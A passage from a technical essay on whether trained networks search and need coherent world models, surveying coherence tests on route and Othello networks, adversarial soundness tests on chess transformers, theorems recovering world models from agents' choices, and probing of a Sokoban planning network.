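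The random routes, which contain many turns that a shortest-path driver would never take, probably helped. But the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the random-walk network also trained on about 39 times as much text as the shortest-path network and had about 17 times as many weights.

A network can thus produce excellent routes on ordinary trips even though its outputs don't fit any coherent map. The experiment contains no evidence that these networks search, so this isn't yet a case of search without a coherent map. The detours don't help decide whether the networks search, because a network that recalls its turns would fail after a detour if it had stored nothing useful for the new situation, and a network that searches would fail if its plans ran along false streets.

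### Othello again, and seating plans

Vafa and colleagues also tested two of the Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and the other on random legal games. The championship network scored 0.00 on compression, 0.65 on distinction precision and 0.27 on distinction recall. The random-game network scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 on the same measures. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's own moves, the championship network produced a valid game 5% of the time, and the random-game network did so 97% of the time.

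Vafa's explanation in the MIT article is that random play includes "even the bad moves championship players wouldn't make". A network trained only on expert games gets little information about whether a move missing from those games is illegal or just weak.

The random-game result also bears on the dispute over local rules, because Singh and colleagues analysed the internals of a network of the same design, also trained on random games. If their findings hold for the network that Vafa and colleagues tested, a large collection of local rules can produce almost perfectly coherent behaviour. Finding such rules inside a network therefore doesn't show that its model of the game is incoherent.

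The large language models of the time did poorly on the same tests. Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about three people in three seats, where the state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left only one arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression. The best compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights. These models are old, so their scores are no guide to current ones. Vafa and colleagues also had to ask each model in words whether a further clue was possible, so an ordinary slip in reasoning would have counted as incoherence.

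### A harder test in chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the probability threshold in the earlier tests is ad hoc, so they test for soundness, which needs no threshold. A network is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal history that leaves one available. Soundness differs from coherence because a sound network could still fail the compression test by accepting different sets of legal moves after two histories that lead to the same position.

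The study used 24 transformers trained on chess transcripts, with six collections of games and four training methods. An opponent program played legal moves as White against each network and tried to provoke an illegal reply. The strongest version of the opponent chose the legal move after which the network assigned the highest probability to an illegal reply. Each network faced 1,000 such attacks, starting from different ten-move openings taken from its training games.

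None of the networks was sound. Those trained on the largest collections made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. But the strongest attack caused one of them, trained on ten million random games to predict the next symbol, to make an illegal move in 97.2% of attempts.

A network trained in the same way on 16 million human games from Lichess seemed much more robust, since the attack succeeded in fewer than 40% of attempts. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was staying close to familiar games, so they started it from random legal openings. After 30 random moves by each side, the attack succeeded 86.4% of the time. The network was much more accurate on positions like those in its training games than on others. Even so, it held up better than the network trained on random games, so the experiment didn't reproduce the clear advantage that Vafa and colleagues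 found for random training data in Othello.

Many of the networks also suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. A position's legal moves barely depend on how long the game has lasted, so a network working from the board alone should stay reliable past move 150. The sudden drop looks like a failure of coherence as well as accuracy.

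The boards that probes recovered from these networks were often more accurate than the networks' play suggested. In one version of the attack, the opponent chose moves that maximised the probe's error about the board. When a network trained on one of the three largest collections then played an illegal move, that move was legal on the probe's board in only 2% to 19% of cases. In the other cases, the activations contained enough information to rule the move out, but the network still played it.

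Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board a probe extracts has no causal role in most of their networks' predictions. They also found that training a network to output the board made almost no difference to its soundness. But their probes read only the last layer, where little computation remains that could use a board, so earlier layers may have relied on one. Either way, tests of behaviour can't rule out an accurate record of the position, because a network may contain one even if its moves fit no coherent model.

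## The argument that search needs a transition model

The case against search in a network with an incoherent map rests on four premises.

1. Search ranks candidates and chooses by the ranking.
2. Ranking actions by merit requires predicting their consequences.
3. Predicting consequences requires a transition model.
4. Unless that model is accurate and coherent, the ranking is worthless.

The conclusion is that a system without a coherent transition model does not search. This doesn't quite follow, because such a system could search and get worthless answers. The argument is stronger if we also assume that training would probably replace a search that never helped with something more useful. A trained network would then be unlikely to contain such a search.

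Most definitions agree that search ranks candidates, but *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) defines it more broadly and calls listing actions and evaluating their consequences "brute-force search". Wentworth's search process takes in a goal, from a fairly wide range of possible goals, and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. Such a process might work backward from the goal and never rank two complete plans. The argument still mostly holds, because working backward also requires information about which actions lead where. Wentworth pairs the search process with a separate world model that it can query. But he treats it as an open problem, not a matter of definition, whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world must contain both.

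### Problems with nothing to simulate

The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of towns. For example, four towns P, Q, R and S might have distances PQ = RS = 2, QR = SP = 3 and PR = QS = 4. Of the three different round trips, P-Q-R-S-P has length 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 10, and the other two have lengths 12 and 14. A program can find the shortest by adding up the distances and comparing the totals.

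Logic puzzles are a clearer example than the program above, which might seem to simulate a drive. Suppose a program must make three statements true: "x or y", "not x, or z" and "not y, or not z". If it starts with x, y and z all true, two of the statements hold. If it switches y to false, all three hold and the search ends. The program scores each candidate by the number of true statements, and no candidate has consequences that unfold over time. A network that solved such puzzles this way would be an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it would have no transition model.

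A defender can accept this and restrict the argument to actions in a world, which is what people worry about in a mesa-optimizer anyway. The puzzle program needs only time to compute any candidate's score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalising good reasoning by agents that are part of their environment, points out that such agents can't call their environment as a function that takes a candidate plan and returns a result, so they have to rely on models. I think this reply succeeds, but it narrows the conclusion from search in general to planning.

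### Scores instead of predictions

Ranking actions by their consequences may not require computing those consequences. On the five-street map, a driver at S could choose just by comparing two stored scores, −3 for the street to B and "never arrives" for the street to A. Training fitted these scores to the outcomes of earlier trips, so they depend on what lies beyond A and B.

A system that only does this hardly counts as searching, for the same reason that a deep Q-network doesn't. A small change would make it search. Suppose A is to the left of S and B is to the right, and the driver proposes whole plans, such as "left, straight" and "right, straight, straight". A scorer trained on past plans and their results rates each plan, and the driver follows the one with the highest rating. The driver now chooses by generating and evaluating candidates, but nothing in the system computes where the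 car would be after the first turn.

Alex Flint describes a more realistic version in a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. A central computer collects video from a group of robots and trains a predictor that takes in a robot's policy and predicts the outcome. The computer then searches for policies with good predicted outcomes. Flint calls the predictor "a very clear world model". It is a world model in a broad sense, but it can predict a policy's outcome without representing any of the states in between.

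The defender's best reply is that a learned score is a compressed transition model. This holds exactly on the five-street map if the scorer can rate any street for any goal, and each score is minus the number of streets the car will drive before it arrives. A score of −1 means the street leads directly to the goal, so an observer who sets each intersection as the goal in turn and notes every −1 will learn where all five streets lead. A scorer this general contains the whole transition function, even if no part of it looks like a map. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *General agents contain world models* for policies that can achieve many different multi-step goals, but they add that it doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan.

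The compression loses information when the scorer handles only one goal. If the goal is always G, every street out of S, B and D gets the right score, and the street out of A gets "never arrives". That score would be the same if the street looped back to A instead of leading to C. Nobody could tell from the scores where the street goes, but the driver would still choose correctly every time. So the reply supports the claim that planning needs some knowledge of transitions, but not the claim that it needs a complete map, because the compressed model can leave out whatever doesn't affect the scores.

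In some tasks, a learned score is useless and only simulation helps. In one such game, a player adds either "A" or "B" to a string each turn, and SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, replaces the result with a hash. After ten turns, the player wins if the hash's first binary digit is 1. Similar strings have unrelated hashes, so experience with earlier games hardly helps in rating a move. A player who guesses wins half the time, but one who computes all four possible endings of the last two turns will find a winning one about 94% of the time, since the chance that all four lose is 1 in 16. If a network played this game well on new strings, we could be fairly sure that it had learned to compute the hash function, which is most of the game's transition function. In driving, by contrast, nearby streets and similar trips have a lot in common, so a learned score can draw on experience with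 one to rate another.

### The world as its own model

A system can also avoid predicting consequences by trying things and seeing what happens. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* compares two ways of picking out a rock by its weight. One is to search a spreadsheet of measurements, which can fail if the spreadsheet has errors or if the searcher matches the chosen entry to the wrong rock. The other is to compare the rocks themselves on a balance scale, which only requires the scale to work.

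Flint's robots have a slower version that relies on the world in this way. At the end of each day, the computer keeps the robots that collected the most of some resource and deploys more like them the next morning. It scores the robots by their real results, so it can pick the best without predicting anything. Flint finds it hard to say where the world model is, and suggests that if there is one, it is spread across the computer, the robots and their surroundings. A coding agent does much the same thing when it writes five versions of a program, runs the tests on each and keeps the one that passes.

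The roboticist Rodney Brooks is the best-known defender of sensing the world directly instead of modeling it. Traditional robots built an internal description of their surroundings and reasoned about that. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argues that this is mostly unnecessary because "the world is its own best model". He says the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot needs to sense it appropriately and often enough.

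One of Brooks's robots, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a force pushing it away, with nearer objects pushing harder, and moved in the direction of the combined push. A second layer of control made it wander, choosing a new random heading every ten seconds or so. A third made it head for distant places, using its measured movement to correct the heading whenever the obstacle-avoiding layer pushed it off course. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, chased moving objects and stopped before hitting them, with a control program that fitted on a single chip of 256 logic gates. Brooks stresses that such robots look goal-directed although their behaviour comes from simpler parts that aren't.

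Brooks did not reject internal representations altogether. Allen's repulsive forces were a representation, and he described them as one. But critics often read his paper *Intelligence without Representation* as a complete rejection, as he remarks in a passage reproduced in a historical retrospective of the same name. *Brooks*, a set of University at Buffalo notes on Brooks's paper, objects that memory, reasoning and taking advice all require concepts, and therefore representations. Even if that is right, the representations needn't include a transition model.

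A more basic problem with using Brooks's robots as evidence about search is that they don't search. Allen adds up forces and never compares one route with another. The robots are good evidence that a machine can behave sensibly without a detailed world model, but a defender of the argument can accept that. Brooks's slogan also applies more naturally to the present than to the future. A driver at S can see two streets without a stored record of where the car is, but can't see from there that the left one leads to a dead end two streets away.

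Finding that out requires actually making the trip, which can't be undone. Search by trial and error works when trials are easy to run and reversible, or when there are many copies to try things on, as with the robots and the coding agent. A network that has to choose a chess move in one pass has neither option, so in this case the defender is right that trying things in the world can't replace a model.

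### Many maps, none of them kept

Flint also proposes a way to plan without storing a world model, in another comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. The method starts with some plan, then repeatedly samples possible world models, scores each one by how well it meets the modelling objective (roughly, how well it fits the observations), and adjusts the plan a little in the direction that would improve it under each model, giving more weight to models with higher scores. It never stores a best model or a set of beliefs about which models are likely. Yet Flint argues that it should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first worked out those beliefs and then planned, though generally with more computation.

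On the street map, let the plan be a single number p, the probability of turning toward A at S, and start it at 0.5. There are two possible maps, the true one and one with the false street A→G. Past trips fit the true map much better, so it gets a weight of 0.9 and the false map a weight of 0.1. Each street adds a penalty of one point, and a trip that gets stuck has a total penalty of 10.

On the true map, A leads to failure (−10) and B leads to G in three streets (−3), so the expected score is −3 − 7p, which has a slope of −7. On the false map, A leads to G in two streets (−2), so the expected score is −3 + p, which has a slope of 1. If the method samples both maps in each round, the combined slope is 0.9 × (−7) + 0.1 × 1 = −6.2. With a step size of 0.05, p drops from 0.5 to 0.19 in the first round and reaches 0 in the second. The car will turn toward B, and the method can discard both maps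 after every round.

I don't think this avoids a transition model, because each sampled map is one for as long as the method uses it, and without one there would be no slope to follow. The method does avoid keeping a lasting record. Another commenter, Q Home, asks whether it must at least store a pointer to the best models. As Flint describes the method, it doesn't need to, because it can score every sampled model afresh. The information about which maps to trust is instead spread over the stored observations, the scoring rule and the procedure that proposes maps.

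The example therefore supports the premise that planning needs a transition model, but it also shows why that model could be hard to find in a network. An auditor who stopped the method in the middle of a round might find the false map in memory and conclude that the system's model of the city was wrong. If the method had time for only one or two rounds, with one sampled map in each, the turns it chose could depend on which maps it sampled. A map reconstructed from many such trips might then fail tests of coherence, even though every sampled map was coherent. Flint suspects that modelling and planning could be even more entangled than this. He says it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version has to keep them separate, but he doesn't claim that it does.

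### Errors that leave the ranking alone

The premise that a flawed model makes the ranking worthless is the weakest of the four. The copy of the street map missing A→C and the copy with the false street A→G each contain one error, but only the false street changes which route ranks first.

The same goes for errors in the scores. If two routes have true scores of −3 and −5, and the model is off by less than 1 on each, it will still rank them correctly. Larger errors are harmless too if they affect both routes equally, as when the model counts every route as four streets too long.

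Incoherence can be just as harmless. Suppose cars can arrive at S from the north or the south, and the driver's model includes the street A→C only after an arrival from the north. This model is incoherent, but a search of either version of the map compares the routes it finds and returns S-B-D-G. If the version for arrivals from the south contained the false street A→G instead, the driver would get stuck after every arrival from the south, but would still be searching.

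A defender can reply that these examples depend on a single trip. If the goal were C, the missing street A→C would matter a great deal. The more goals a system has to serve, the fewer errors are harmless, since every street is on the best route to somewhere. Search also tends to find the harmful errors, because a planner that picks the highest-scoring candidate will choose a false shortcut but is unaffected by a missing dead end. In some worlds, almost any error ruins the plan. In the hash game, a model that gets one digit of the next string wrong cannot predict the hash after that.

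These are good reasons to expect a capable planner to have a fairly good model, but they don't show that the model has to be accurate everywhere. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent's models have to fit inside the environment they describe, so they will usually have to leave things out. People plan journeys without a complete and accurate model, so search can't require one. The assumption about training doesn't show that the model has to be accurate everywhere either. Training would tend to remove a search that gave worthless rankings on the training tasks, but it would leave one that ranked well on those tasks and badly elsewhere.

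### Four claims about what search needs

"Search needs a world model" can mean at least four things, each stronger than the one before.

1. Search needs an evaluator. This is close to true by definition, because without some evaluation the candidates couldn't affect the choice. The logic-puzzle program needs nothing more.
2. Search needs an evaluator that is sensitive to consequences. This is false of logic puzzles but true of any search that reliably finds good actions. A driver who ranked routes alphabetically would be searching, but would reach G only by luck.
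3. Search needs some transition knowledge. This holds for a planner that must commit to an action before seeing the result, though the knowledge may take the form of learned scores or be spread across many temporary models. A system that can try its options for real and compare the results can do without it.
4. Search needs a coherent transition model. The driver whose map depends on the direction of arrival is a counterexample. Useful search may still come close to needing one where small errors ruin every prediction, as in the hash game.

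## Theorems that recover a world model from a capable agent

Several theorems start from how well an agent performs and derive what it must know about its world to perform that well. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970 as *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep some outcome steady. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps the indoor temperature steady despite random changes outside. Conant and Ashby presented their result as proof that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must involve a model of what it regulates.

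Their proof covers much less than that. The system is in some state S, the regulator sees S and picks an action R, and the two together produce an outcome Z. The best regulator makes Z as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises the entropy of Z. Suppose a thermostat sometimes responds to the same state with an action that leads to 20 degrees and sometimes with one that leads to 21. It could make the temperature more predictable by always picking the action that leads to whichever temperature is more common overall, so an optimal regulator never produces two different outcomes from the same state. It might still alternate between actions that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count that as unnecessary complexity. So the simplest optimal regulator always does the same thing in the same state, and they call this fixed mapping from states to actions a model.

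In reinforcement learning, such a mapping is called a policy, as *good regulator theorem* (2021) points out. Richens and colleagues add that the policy could even be constant. For example, suppose a canal beside a river has a gate that is always shut. The flow through the canal is zero whatever the river does, so the gate is a perfect regulator, and by Conant and Ashby's definition it is also a model of the river.

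Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), suggests that the original Good Regulator paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". His own example of an empty model is a regulator that outputs its input unchanged. He also notes that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it doesn't have to reconstruct that state.

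Wentworth then repairs the theorem by giving the regulator its information in two batches. The regulator can't look at the first batch, X, again, so it has to store a summary, M. The second batch determines which decision problem it faces. If the possible problems are varied enough, any two different beliefs about the system will lead to different best choices in at least one of them, so M has to preserve everything X reveals about S. If the regulator also has reason to store as little as possible, M will contain nothing else. M is then equivalent to the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to each state after seeing X.

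Unlike the original, this result concerns something inside the regulator. But M represents the system's state, so it is not a transition model. In the street map example, M would contain the streets only if their layout were one of the unknown facts in S.

### Reading probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues aim to recover the transition function itself. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the full current state. It must also be "communicating", meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The five-street map fails this condition because a car that enters C can never leave. Adding two streets, one from C to S and one from G to S, is enough to meet it.

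To give the agent something uncertain to learn, suppose there are roadworks at S. A driver who turns right there reaches B with probability 0.7 and is otherwise diverted to A. At intersections with only one exit, turning left and turning right lead down the same street.

The agent takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A simple goal is to reach some state, or to take some action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be chained, as in "reach D, then S, then A", and the number of simple goals in the chain is its depth. Goals can also offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer.

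An agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal of depth at most n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.2, if the best policy achieves a goal 50% of the time, the agent has to achieve it at least 40% of the time.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. The car starts at G, where turning left and turning right both lead to S, so the first action can serve as a signal. The agent's goal is to do one of two things:

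- turn left now, and then reach B on at most k of ten right turns at S;
- turn right now, and then reach B on more than k of ten right turns at S.

Because the agent can't influence the roadworks, it can only pick the likelier bet and then keep returning to S until it has made ten attempts. Dead ends would invalidate the proof because they could prevent the agent from returning. An observer raises k one step at a time and watches for the agent to switch bets.

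| k | Chance of reaching B at most k times | Chance of reaching B more than k times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and on "at most k" from k = 7, so the observer correctly estimates the probability as 0.7. In general, the agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always close to the number of attempts times the true probability. A less reliable agent may switch early or late. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at k = 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

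Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. The observer needs only the agent's choices, not its activations or weights.

### How accurate the recovered model is

If P is the true probability of a transition, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt adds two links to the goal, one for taking the action in the right place and one for its result. The signal adds one more, so a depth of n = 51 allows 25 attempts. For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and P = 0.5, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.10. For P = 0.01 it is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable without revealing whether a rare event is possible. For P = 0.01, guaranteeing an error of no more than a tenth of P would require goals 19,801 links deep.

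Greater goal depth can offset a high failure rate. With δ = 0.75, the bound is twice as large as for a perfect agent, but raising the depth from 51 to 201 brings it back down. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if its guarantee extends to deep enough goals.

When P is 0 or 1, the bound is zero. No agent with δ below 1 can bet on something impossible when the alternative is certain. If all the streets were reliable, the bets would recover them all exactly, and a false street such as A→G could not appear in the result.

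For agents with a very small δ and a large number of attempts n, the paper also gives an error that shrinks in proportion to δ/√n plus 1/n, whereas the general bound shrinks as 1/√n. The two rates are compatible because the general bound is loose. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and, for a perfect agent, guarantees only that the median number of successes lies within one standard deviation of the mean. When attempts are independent, the median lies within one success of the mean. In the example with 25 attempts and P = 0.5, a perfect agent switches at 12 or 13, so the actual error is 0.02, compared with the 0.10 that the bound allows.

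The faster rate doesn't help with rare events, because it also requires the expected numbers of both successes and failures to be large. With 25 attempts at P = 0.01, the most likely result is no successes (78%), so even a perfect agent always bets on "at most k", and the observer estimates P as zero.

These theorems guarantee accuracy, but they don't include a test of coherence like the one Vafa and colleagues used. The observer reads only the first action of each task and records one number per transition, so the recovered table can't show whether the agent would act on a different world model if it had reached the same state by a different route.

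### Short horizons and failed goals

The bound is useless at a depth of 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about myopic agents, whose goals must all come true at the next step. Even an optimal myopic agent's policy places no limit on any single transition probability. For instance, a driver at S who always turns right when told to reach B next shows only that turning right is at least as likely to work as turning left. The two chances could be 0.7 and 0.2, or 0.02 and 0.01, or equal. A myopic agent might still consult a perfect model at every step, but its choices wouldn't prove it.

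The paper also tests the recovery procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action can have up to five outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount. The researchers used a simpler bet, between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities for some settings.

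| Depth setting of the bets | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models, as long as the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, since no real agent is likely to meet a performance bound on every goal.

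Deeper bets barely helped with the least experienced agents, presumably because the errors came from the agents' own knowledge rather than the procedure. The agents were model-based, meaning each built a table of transition probabilities from its experience and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that table. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction works in practice on agents that have an explicit model, but not that an agent trained without one would acquire it.

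Richens and colleagues point out that the procedure recovers the agent's beliefs instead of the facts if one assumption changes slightly, so that the agent must be nearly optimal according to its own model, whether or not that model is true. If a driver planned flawlessly on a map with the false street A→G, the procedure would recover that street from her bets.

### Random moves and hidden states

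The original theorem covers only agents that never randomise and always see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, but with a trade-off.

For agents that randomise, δ has to be below 1/2. The chances of the two sides of a bet add up to 1, so an agent that tosses a coin to pick a side succeeds half the time. That is always at least half as good as the best choice, but the coin tosses carry no information about the world. When δ is below 1/2, the agent must favour the better side whenever the gap between the two is large enough. The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. With 25 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the error bound is about 0.18 instead of 0.10.

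Oddly, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so after making its first choice the agent can move at random. Sooner or later it will take the right action in the right place often enough, though it may never find out that it has succeeded. It only has to get the first choice right, and that choice depends on a single transition probability.

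Cifuentes thinks a penalty for slowness might make the result false. The result would certainly be false in some environments if the goals were stated in terms of what the agent observes. For example, if all states look alike, an agent can be optimal for such goals without knowing anything about the transitions.

The 2025 proof relies on goals that repeat one uncertain step many times. Even when such a goal is 51 links deep, the hard part is estimating how often that step succeeds, rather than planning far ahead. Real tasks with 51 different steps would be much harder.

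Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. A bet on 25 attempts, written out in full, covers all 33,554,432 possible sequences of successes and failures. He replaces it with a choice between two sequences, such as three successes in a row or eight failures in a row. For deterministic agents with δ below 1/2, the error then shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than the general bound for the original goals.

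### New goals and changed worlds

A transition model doesn't contain everything an agent might need to know. Suppose a machine has a lamp and a buzzer that always come on together. The transition function gives the chance that pressing a button sets them off, but it is the same whether the lamp triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the lamp. An agent that only has to pursue new goals with this machine can ignore the difference. If someone removes the lamp, though, the agent needs to know which triggers which to predict whether the buzzer will still work.

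Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Richens and colleagues combine the two results to conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. So an agent could pass all the betting tests and still have a model that is useless once the environment changes.

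### Competence in some places only

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the assumption that one failure rate covers every goal. They prove that for a suboptimal deterministic agent that chooses its actions from the goal and current state alone, no failure rate below 1 can hold at every goal depth. This is compatible with the 2025 theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it weakens the argument that, because the depth n can be made as large as we like, even an agent with a high failure rate must have an extremely accurate model. The restriction to the current state is severe, though, since an agent usually has to remember which parts of a goal it has already completed.

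Instead of assuming general competence, Lu and colleagues test one transition at a time. If the agent's bets about that transition are good enough, they certify it, and the error of the recovered probability is then at most

(1/(1 − 2δ)) × (1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P)),

for δ below 1/2. In their experiments with goals of depth 100, the 2025 bound allowed an error of about 5.3%, and the new one allowed 0.67%. The new bound isn't always tighter, because the part that depends on δ doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. With δ = 0.2 and P = 0.5, the older bound is already the better of the two at a depth of 101. The certification also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to check the agent against.

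In one of their experiments, an agent learned an incomplete map of a 625-state maze from experience and planned its routes with A*, a standard search algorithm. When the researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door by near-optimal routes. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it wandered erratically and often got stuck in loops. The agent used A* in both tasks, so its search worked with an incomplete map, but only where the map was good enough.

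Lu and colleagues also prove that bad performance can't identify an agent's model. When an agent does badly at a set of goals, they can construct a false world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. A driver who heads for A on the way to G makes a mistake on the real map, but her choice would be optimal if the street A→G existed. Her choice doesn't show whether she believes in that street or has the right map and plans badly, so they make no claim about transitions that fail certification.

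### What this means for search

Cifuentes cites the 2025 paper by its earlier title, *General agents need world models*. The later title replaces "need" with "contain", which fits the proof better. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can work out the transition function from a broadly capable agent's choices, but not that the agent uses that function to plan.

An observer could recover a good model of an environment from an agent that relies on a lookup table and never predicts the result of an action or compares two plans. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 bets for each, someone who knew the true probabilities could make a table of the right first action for all 50,000 bets. An agent could read its first action from this table and then move at random, as in Cifuentes's proof, and it would achieve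 each of these goals as often as any agent could.

Such a table covers only the goals that the proof uses. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no table could hold an answer for every deep goal. An agent that handled them all would have to compute its answers. It might do this by searching or by using learned rules that turn a goal directly into an action, and the theorem applies to both.

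The theorem also leaves out many agents that do search. Leela has only one goal, to win at chess, and nobody can offer it a bet about some other outcome. The theorem also doesn't cover a driver who plans every trip on a map that is missing the street A→C, but only ever drives from S to G.

So broad competence over many steps is good evidence that an agent has knowledge of transitions, whether or not it searches. But if the procedure recovers a poor model, the agent may still know more than its choices reveal. Richens and colleagues note that errors in planning can hide good knowledge of the environment, and suggest that probes might find knowledge the procedure misses.

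## A Sokoban network that plans with part of a transition model

An agent's choices can reveal that it has knowledge of transitions, but not whether it plans with that knowledge. Finding that out requires looking inside the trained network. One of the most thoroughly studied networks plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. When the agent walks into a box, the box moves one square further if nothing is in the way. The agent can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

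### A network with no model supplied

Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained the original network by reward alone in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. The network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for each box it took off a target and a small amount for every step.

The network's design suits a grid. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board, which makes 96 channels in total. A layer updates its channels with kernels, which are 3×3 blocks of weights that compute a square's new value from the square itself and its eight neighbours. The same kernel applies everywhere on the board. A separate connection passes a summary of the whole board back into the network, but detailed information about position travels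 one square at a time.

The network runs its three layers three times before each move, feeding the last layer's output back into the first. It also carries its channels from one move to the next, so a computation can continue across moves.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour instead of mechanism. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and improve when given more time. Their network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Three networks with built-in planning structures did worse: one that simulates possible futures solved 84%, one that builds a search tree solved 57%, and one that imitates a standard planning algorithm solved 56%. Guez and colleagues' network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its solve rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

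Good rules of thumb could also carry over to new levels, though, so the effect of extra time is more informative.

### Extra time, and walking in circles

Guez and colleagues gave the trained network extra time to compute by blocking its first few actions, which kept the board the same. The network then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and found that six of these "thinking steps" raised the solve rate by 4.7 percentage points.

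The extra time seems to help by preventing hasty pushes. On levels that the network solved only with the six thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without them. Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer solutions. But the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps, and the network solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more.

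Even without forced delays, the network often wastes moves at the start of a level. It walks in a small loop, touches no box and returns to where it began. Each of these steps costs it reward, so it is odd that training didn't remove the habit. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the loops buy time to compute, and they offer several pieces of evidence:

- Most loops start within the first five steps of a level, when a bad push can do the most damage.
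- Six forced thinking steps eliminate about 75% of these early loops.
- When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the network then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- When they retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower penalty, it stood still more and walked in loops less.

I find the replacement experiment the most convincing, because it removes the walking but gives the network the same amount of time. But the loops needn't involve anything like a decision to stall. A probe trained to detect whether the network was in a loop did poorly, which suggests that the network doesn't represent whether it is looping. Training could have favoured harmless movement whenever no push has strong enough support.

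### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues, whose definition of planning allows any method of predicting consequences, looked for a plan in the network's activations. They trained another copy of the network and probed it for two facts about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe chose between up, down, left, right and never.

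Probes that read only the 32 numbers for a single square did far better than probes given the raw board. Letting them read the neighbouring squares as well made little difference. So the network stores what will happen at a square in the numbers for that square. When all the predictions are drawn together as arrows, the arrows usually link up into paths from boxes to targets.

These maps change while the network computes. In some of Bush and colleagues' examples, the network replaces an appealing but impossible route with a longer one. In others, it switches which box goes to which target. Paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, and the researchers compare this to a parallel bidirectional search. When they held the agent still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved as the network computed.

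Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network plans far ahead. Their probe for box pushes correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the plan affects behaviour. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. To redirect it, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random directions of similar size.

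| What the intervention redirects | Directions added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
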